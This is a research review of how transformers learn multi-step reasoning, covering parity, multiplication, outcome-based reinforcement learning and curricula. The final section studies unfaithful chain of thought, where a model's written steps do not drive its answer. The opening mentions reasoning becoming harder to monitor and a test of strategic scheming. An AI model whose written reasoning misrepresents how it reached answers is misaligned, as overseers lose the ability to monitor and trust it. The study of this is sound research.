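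Time horizons don't measure the number of sequential reasoning steps, since a long task may consist mostly of parallel work. However, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra clearly did much better on tasks that require serial reasoning. Adding 500 filler tokens still raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, but adding ten lowered its accuracy on a numerical test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

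Gradient descent can therefore train a language model to chain facts internally, and a failure in one generation of models doesn't reliably predict failure in the next. But models learn this skill late. Allen-Zhu's models had almost perfect single lookups when their two-hop answers were barely above chance, and even Astra loses accuracy as chains get longer. This is expected under premise 3 of the shortcut argument, that a shortcut takes fewer steps and examples to learn than the core feature. However, successive models differ in size, data, training methods and sometimes architecture, so the trend across them can't show how much more training each extra hop requires.

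Architecture may matter a great deal in Astra's case. Kahn (2026) reports that part of the model uses recurrent depth, the repeated use of the same layers that let the small transformers of Kohli and colleagues combine facts they had seen only separately. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, a co-author of Balesni's, said Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor because of greater intelligence and not "architecture changes". He was not explaining the model's two-hop accuracy. Determining how much recurrence contributes to that accuracy would require training two models that differ only in whether they repeat layers, then comparing them on the same chains.

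## What written steps, intermediate labels and rewards change

A language model can usually write out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model no longer has to complete the whole chain in one pass through its layers. As with educated scratchpads, training data that contain the steps also provide a training signal for each one. Parity isolates the effect of these signals because even a shallow network can represent it, so the only difficulty is learning it.

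### Parity as a tree of small products

Suppose the label is the product of eight secret inputs out of 16. There are 12,870 possible sets of eight, and near misses give no clue. But a network can also build the product in pairs. If z₁ to z₈ are the secret inputs, the tree looks like this:

| level | products |
|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ = z₁z₂, p₂ = z₃z₄, p₃ = z₅z₆, p₄ = z₇z₈ |
| 2 | p₅ = p₁p₂, p₆ = p₃p₄ |
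| 3 | y = p₅p₆ |

If the training data give the correct values of p₁ to p₆, the network can solve seven easy problems instead of one hard one. To learn p₁, it has to find the right pair among 16 inputs, which have 120 possible pairs. To learn the label, it has to find the right pair among the 16 inputs and the six earlier products, which have 231 possible pairs. The seven searches have 1,211 candidates in total. For a product of 32 inputs out of 64, there are about 97,000 candidates with intermediate labels and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ without them.

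Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed how this affects gradient descent. Their one-layer transformer writes the products one after another. For each product, the attention layer averages the values at earlier positions, and a fixed function φ turns the average into a product. Since φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1,

φ((a + b)/2) = ab

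for any a and b that are +1 or −1. The model therefore only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step.

They first trained the model with teacher forcing, which gives each step the correct values of all earlier steps instead of the model's own outputs. With somewhat more than d² examples for d inputs, the model can then learn the whole tree in a single large gradient step. At the start, the model attends equally to all earlier positions, and the gradient for a product p contains the average of p·x_a·x_b for every pair of earlier positions a and b. For the correct pair, p equals x_a·x_b, so the average is exactly 1. For any other pair, the average is only sampling noise of about 1/√n for n examples. The two correct positions therefore get a gradient of order 1/d², which is clearly larger than the gradient for the other positions.

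Kim and Suzuki proved that when the number of secret inputs grows in proportion to d, a model trained without intermediate labels for any number of gradient steps polynomial in d does not do noticeably better than always answering 0. This result assumes exponentially many examples and small worst-case errors in the gradients. For more realistic amounts of data, the theorem is weaker, because different parities correlate slightly by chance in a finite sample. With d¹⁵ examples, it guarantees only that training takes more than about d steps, compared with one step when the model has the intermediate labels.

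In their experiments with 64 inputs, 32 of them secret, and 100,000 examples, a model trained only on the final label soon gave outputs near 0 for every input and stayed there. With teacher forcing, the model solved the task, but its final answers improved only once almost all the intermediate products were correct, because a single unlearned product leaves the final answer no better than chance.

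The intermediate labels also reveal a lot about the secret set. The label for p₁ depends on only two secret inputs, so it helps identify them, but only someone who already knows the set could provide it. Many practical tasks don't have this problem. For example, anyone who knows long multiplication can write out the steps for any two numbers.

### When the model has to use its own steps

At test time, the model builds on its own earlier steps without correction. If it also does this in training, the first steps it produces are useless, because its attention averages many unrelated values, the average is close to 0, and φ turns nearly every product into −1 regardless of the input. The model then has nothing to learn the later steps from. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, a model trained this way got better at the intermediate steps, but its final answers stayed at chance and training eventually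 became unstable.

Kim and Suzuki solved this by adding a filter. The model also processes random inputs without labels, and if a product comes out as −1 on all of them, the filter sets the outputs at the next level to 0. The first level can then learn without interference, and once a level becomes informative, the next can start learning. They proved that this takes log₂k updates for k secret inputs, so three for 8 inputs and five for 32. The method doesn't use teacher forcing, but it still needs intermediate labels because the loss compares every step with its correct value.

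Written steps can also let a model compute things that it could not otherwise represent. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, studied a task in which a series of actions each change a state. If the actions can be any permutations of five or more items, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the final state directly for lists of every length, unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false. If it writes down the state after each action, one layer is enough. They proved that a one-layer transformer learns to do this by gradient descent when it is trained first on single steps and then on chains of two.

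How well the method works on chains longer than those in training depends on the actions. When the actions are rotations, such as adding a number modulo 6, exactly one action leads from a given state to a given next state. A model trained on chains of one and two steps then solves much longer chains, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. With arbitrary permutations, the guarantee extends only to chains twice as long as those in training.

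Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to distractors, wrong actions that a model can read and still write the correct state. For example, 24 of the 120 permutations of five items send item 1 to item 2. Distractors weaken the training signal to focus on the right action, and the model's attention becomes too diffuse when the list gets longer. This is unlikely to fully explain their experiments, which compared permutations of five items with rotations of six. A random wrong action gives the right next state almost as often for the rotations, one time in six, as for the permutations, one time in five.

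A model can also learn to solve longer problems by training on its own solutions. In each round, it writes solutions to problems twice as long as those it last trained on, then trains on them. Huang and colleagues proved that the length it can solve doubles each round, so nine rounds take it from 2 steps to 1,024 without any new correct answers from outside.

### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication shows what happens when the intermediate labels are missing from a task that people can break down easily. To calculate 8331 × 5015, one works from right to left. For each digit of the answer, one adds the relevant products of digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of this running sum, and carries the rest:

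| digit of the answer, from the right | sum of digit products | carry | running sum | digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1×1 + 3×5 = 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 = 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 = 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 3×5 + 8×0 = 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 8×5 = 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

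The answer is 41,779,965. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems with only the digits of the final answer as labels. It got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the whole products. A 12-layer model did no better. But Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning brought a model with 2 billion weights to 95% accuracy, so size and training can still matter.

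The small model learned the first, second and last digits of the answer almost immediately, and the third later. It never mastered the four digits in between. Once it had learned the others, only these four still produced a gradient, but their loss had stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. When they changed single digits in the input, the middle digits of the model's answer did not respond to all the input digits they depend on.

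Arithmetic suggests why small improvements are hard to find. Suppose a model has the running sum for a middle digit except for one product of two random digits. Its best guess is right only when the missing product ends in 0, which happens 27% of the time. With two products missing, it is right 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. As in parity, most of the benefit comes only when the model has all the parts. However, networks learning parity go through long stretches of flat loss before they suddenly succeed, so a flat loss over 60 passes through the data doesn't prove that the model could never have learned the task.

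Bai and colleagues taught the task to the same two-layer architecture in two other ways, which shows that the model was large enough for it. In the first, they started with training examples that included written steps, then removed eight tokens of those steps after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model solved every test problem without writing any steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for the answer.

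The other method used no written steps at all. Bai and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded two attention heads in the second layer for predicting the running sum ĉ at each digit:

total loss = loss on the digits + λ × average squared error in predicting ĉ

Here λ sets the weight of the extra term. Accuracy rose to 99%, and the model now learned the outer digits before the inner ones. The extra labels work like the intermediate terms of a staircase function, and the model can benefit from them without writing out any steps.

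The difficulty also depends on how the problem is laid out. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that distant digits have to interact only because the model receives the numbers as one long row. In a two-dimensional grid of digit pairs, every step is local, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But the grid already pairs the digits that have to be multiplied, so the network doesn't have to learn to pair them.

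### Learning steps from rewards for the final answer

Current reasoning models learn much of their written reasoning without step-by-step labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete attempts at a problem, a checker gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient is

E[reward × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)]

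When only the final answer is rewarded, every step in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including useless ones, so it isn't obvious that this training teaches correct steps. Abbe and colleagues proved that a scratchpad with no target text doesn't help on one hard graph task, but their model started from random weights.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analysed a model whose input describes two separate chains of n points joined by arrows. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets the reward if this is the correct end. At first it is only slightly more likely to step forward than backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain.

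A simplified calculation shows why distance matters. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a jump to a random point and is otherwise correct. After a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. If the starting point is m steps from the end and p is the chance of a jump, the expected reward is about

½ + ½(1 − p)^m

The last column shows how strongly this reward responds to a small reduction in p:

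| steps to the end | expected reward | response to a reduction in p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.5006 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.5000 | 0.00000001 |

When the model starts 100 steps from the end, almost every attempt includes a jump, so a correct answer is luck and can't be used to judge the individual steps. Avoiding jumps increases the reward immediately if the model starts only three steps away. Because it applies the same rule at every point, what it learns near the end also works far from it.

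Ran-Milo and colleagues proved both halves of this for a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward reliably in time that grows only as n². It then also solves problems that start farther away. If all the problems start at a distance proportional to n, the model's behaviour hardly changes until training time is exponential in n. The proof trains only the attention weights and uses exact average gradients, but simpler versions of the experiment without these restrictions showed the same pattern.

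They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on systems of arithmetic equations, with rewards for correct final answers in the required format. Its accuracy on problems of difficulty 15 was:

| difficulty of the training problems | accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better after training only on problems easier than the test than after training only on problems as hard as the test. Easy problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very easy problems was not enough. Training only on hard problems taught the model more than the theory predicts, which is almost nothing.

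The rewards favoured orderly reasoning. In a version of the equation task with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question and then calculated the values forward. In theory, a model could move back and forth along the correct chain and still eventually receive the reward.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Easy problems help most when the steps up in difficulty are not too large. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved this in *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence* for the kind of state-tracking task described above, again with rewards only for the final state. Their model can already carry out a single action perfectly and only has to learn which action in the list to apply next.

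Let Δ be the margin at each step, meaning the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. For a problem with L steps, the push toward better attention is then proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny as long as the model rarely gets through all L steps. The second becomes small once it hardly makes mistakes. Some values are:

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
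|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | 0.00000000000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

At Δ = 0.5, the model learns only from the five-step problems. Training on them raises Δ until the model can also learn from the 15-step problems, which in turn prepare it for 45-step problems. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. It is harder than the table suggests, because Δ is lower on longer problems, where the model has to pick the right action from a longer list.

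If the next problem length is many times greater, the model solves the short problems almost perfectly before the long ones become learnable, and by then the short problems provide little gradient. The model still improves slightly, but its reward on the long problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. If the ratio between lengths is moderate, the short problems still provide a useful gradient when the longer ones become learnable, and the proven bound on the waiting time is shorter by a factor that grows as a power of the number of states.

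In an experiment with addition modulo 96, a model learned five-step problems from rewards alone, but not 15-step or 45-step problems when trained on either length alone. When it trained on a mixture of all three lengths, it learned even the 45-step problems. On a mixture of 5-step and 35-step problems, its reward on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout training. The model therefore needed the 15-step problems to learn the 45-step ones, since 35-step problems should otherwise be easier than 45-step ones.

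Labels for each step make this bridge less important. Huang and colleagues proved that a model trained with supervision and teacher forcing can learn problems much longer than those at which rewards for the final state stop working. With teacher forcing, the training signal for one step doesn't depend on whether the model gets all the others right.

Both theories about rewards assume the model starts with some relevant skill, so they explain how it learns to join steps, not how it first learns to perform them. They also measure difficulty only by chain length. Real problems can also be hard because they need rare knowledge or a search among many approaches, and a smooth range of lengths won't help with those difficulties.

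Models that use long written reasoning now prove open mathematical results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that month with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). These results show that models can learn very long reasoning chains, but not that they learn them easily.

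### Written steps that the answer ignores

A model can write down correct steps and still get its answer some other way. Rewards for final answers can't rule this out, because they are the same whether or not the answer depends on the steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how it can arise in ordinary next-token training. They trained small transformers on chains of arithmetic modulo 97, such as

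2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The model can get the final number from the written step with one operation, or directly from the original problem with two. To make the two routes conflict, Wang and colleagues replaced a number in the problem with a random one in a share ε₁ of the training examples, and did the same to the intermediate result (18 here) in a share ε₂. The final answer was always the one for the uncorrupted problem.

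After training, the researchers changed the intermediate result to see whether the model's answer would change too. When the noise in the written steps (ε₂) was low, the answer changed, so the model was using the step. Above a certain noise threshold, the answer hardly changed, and the model often wrote a wrong step followed by the right answer. The threshold was higher when the problems contained more errors. Noise in the written steps, rather than in the final labels, therefore caused the model to stop using the intermediate step.

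The model kept using the written step even when the original problem was slightly more reliable, and also when the data contained no errors and both routes always gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, since using the written step saves an operation. On problems with three operations, the written step could contain more errors before the model began to skip it. Moving the written step in front of the problem didn't change the pattern, so its position was not the reason.

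For predicting the final answer, the written step was the easier feature to use and the original problem the harder one. With errors in 10% of the steps and 1% of the problems, the written step was right about 90% of the time and the problem about 99%. The model first relied on the written step, then became uncertain whenever the two implied different answers, and finally used the problem and ignored the step. The model learned the simpler feature first, as premise 3 of the shortcut argument predicts, but with enough training the more predictive one replaced it. This made the answers more accurate and the written reasoning less informative about how the model reached them.

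Cues in the problem can also lead a model to skip steps. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models followed a hint about the answer and then wrote a justification for it. To imitate this, they used problems of the form (a − b) × c modulo 38 and treated c values of 0, 2 and 19 as shortcuts, because the answer is then often 0. They report that the model skipped steps more on these problems, but their test can't establish this. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the intermediate result, and if c is 19, a random change to that result leaves the answer the same half the time. Averaged over the three values of c, even a model that always used the written step would give the same answer after about 52% of such changes.
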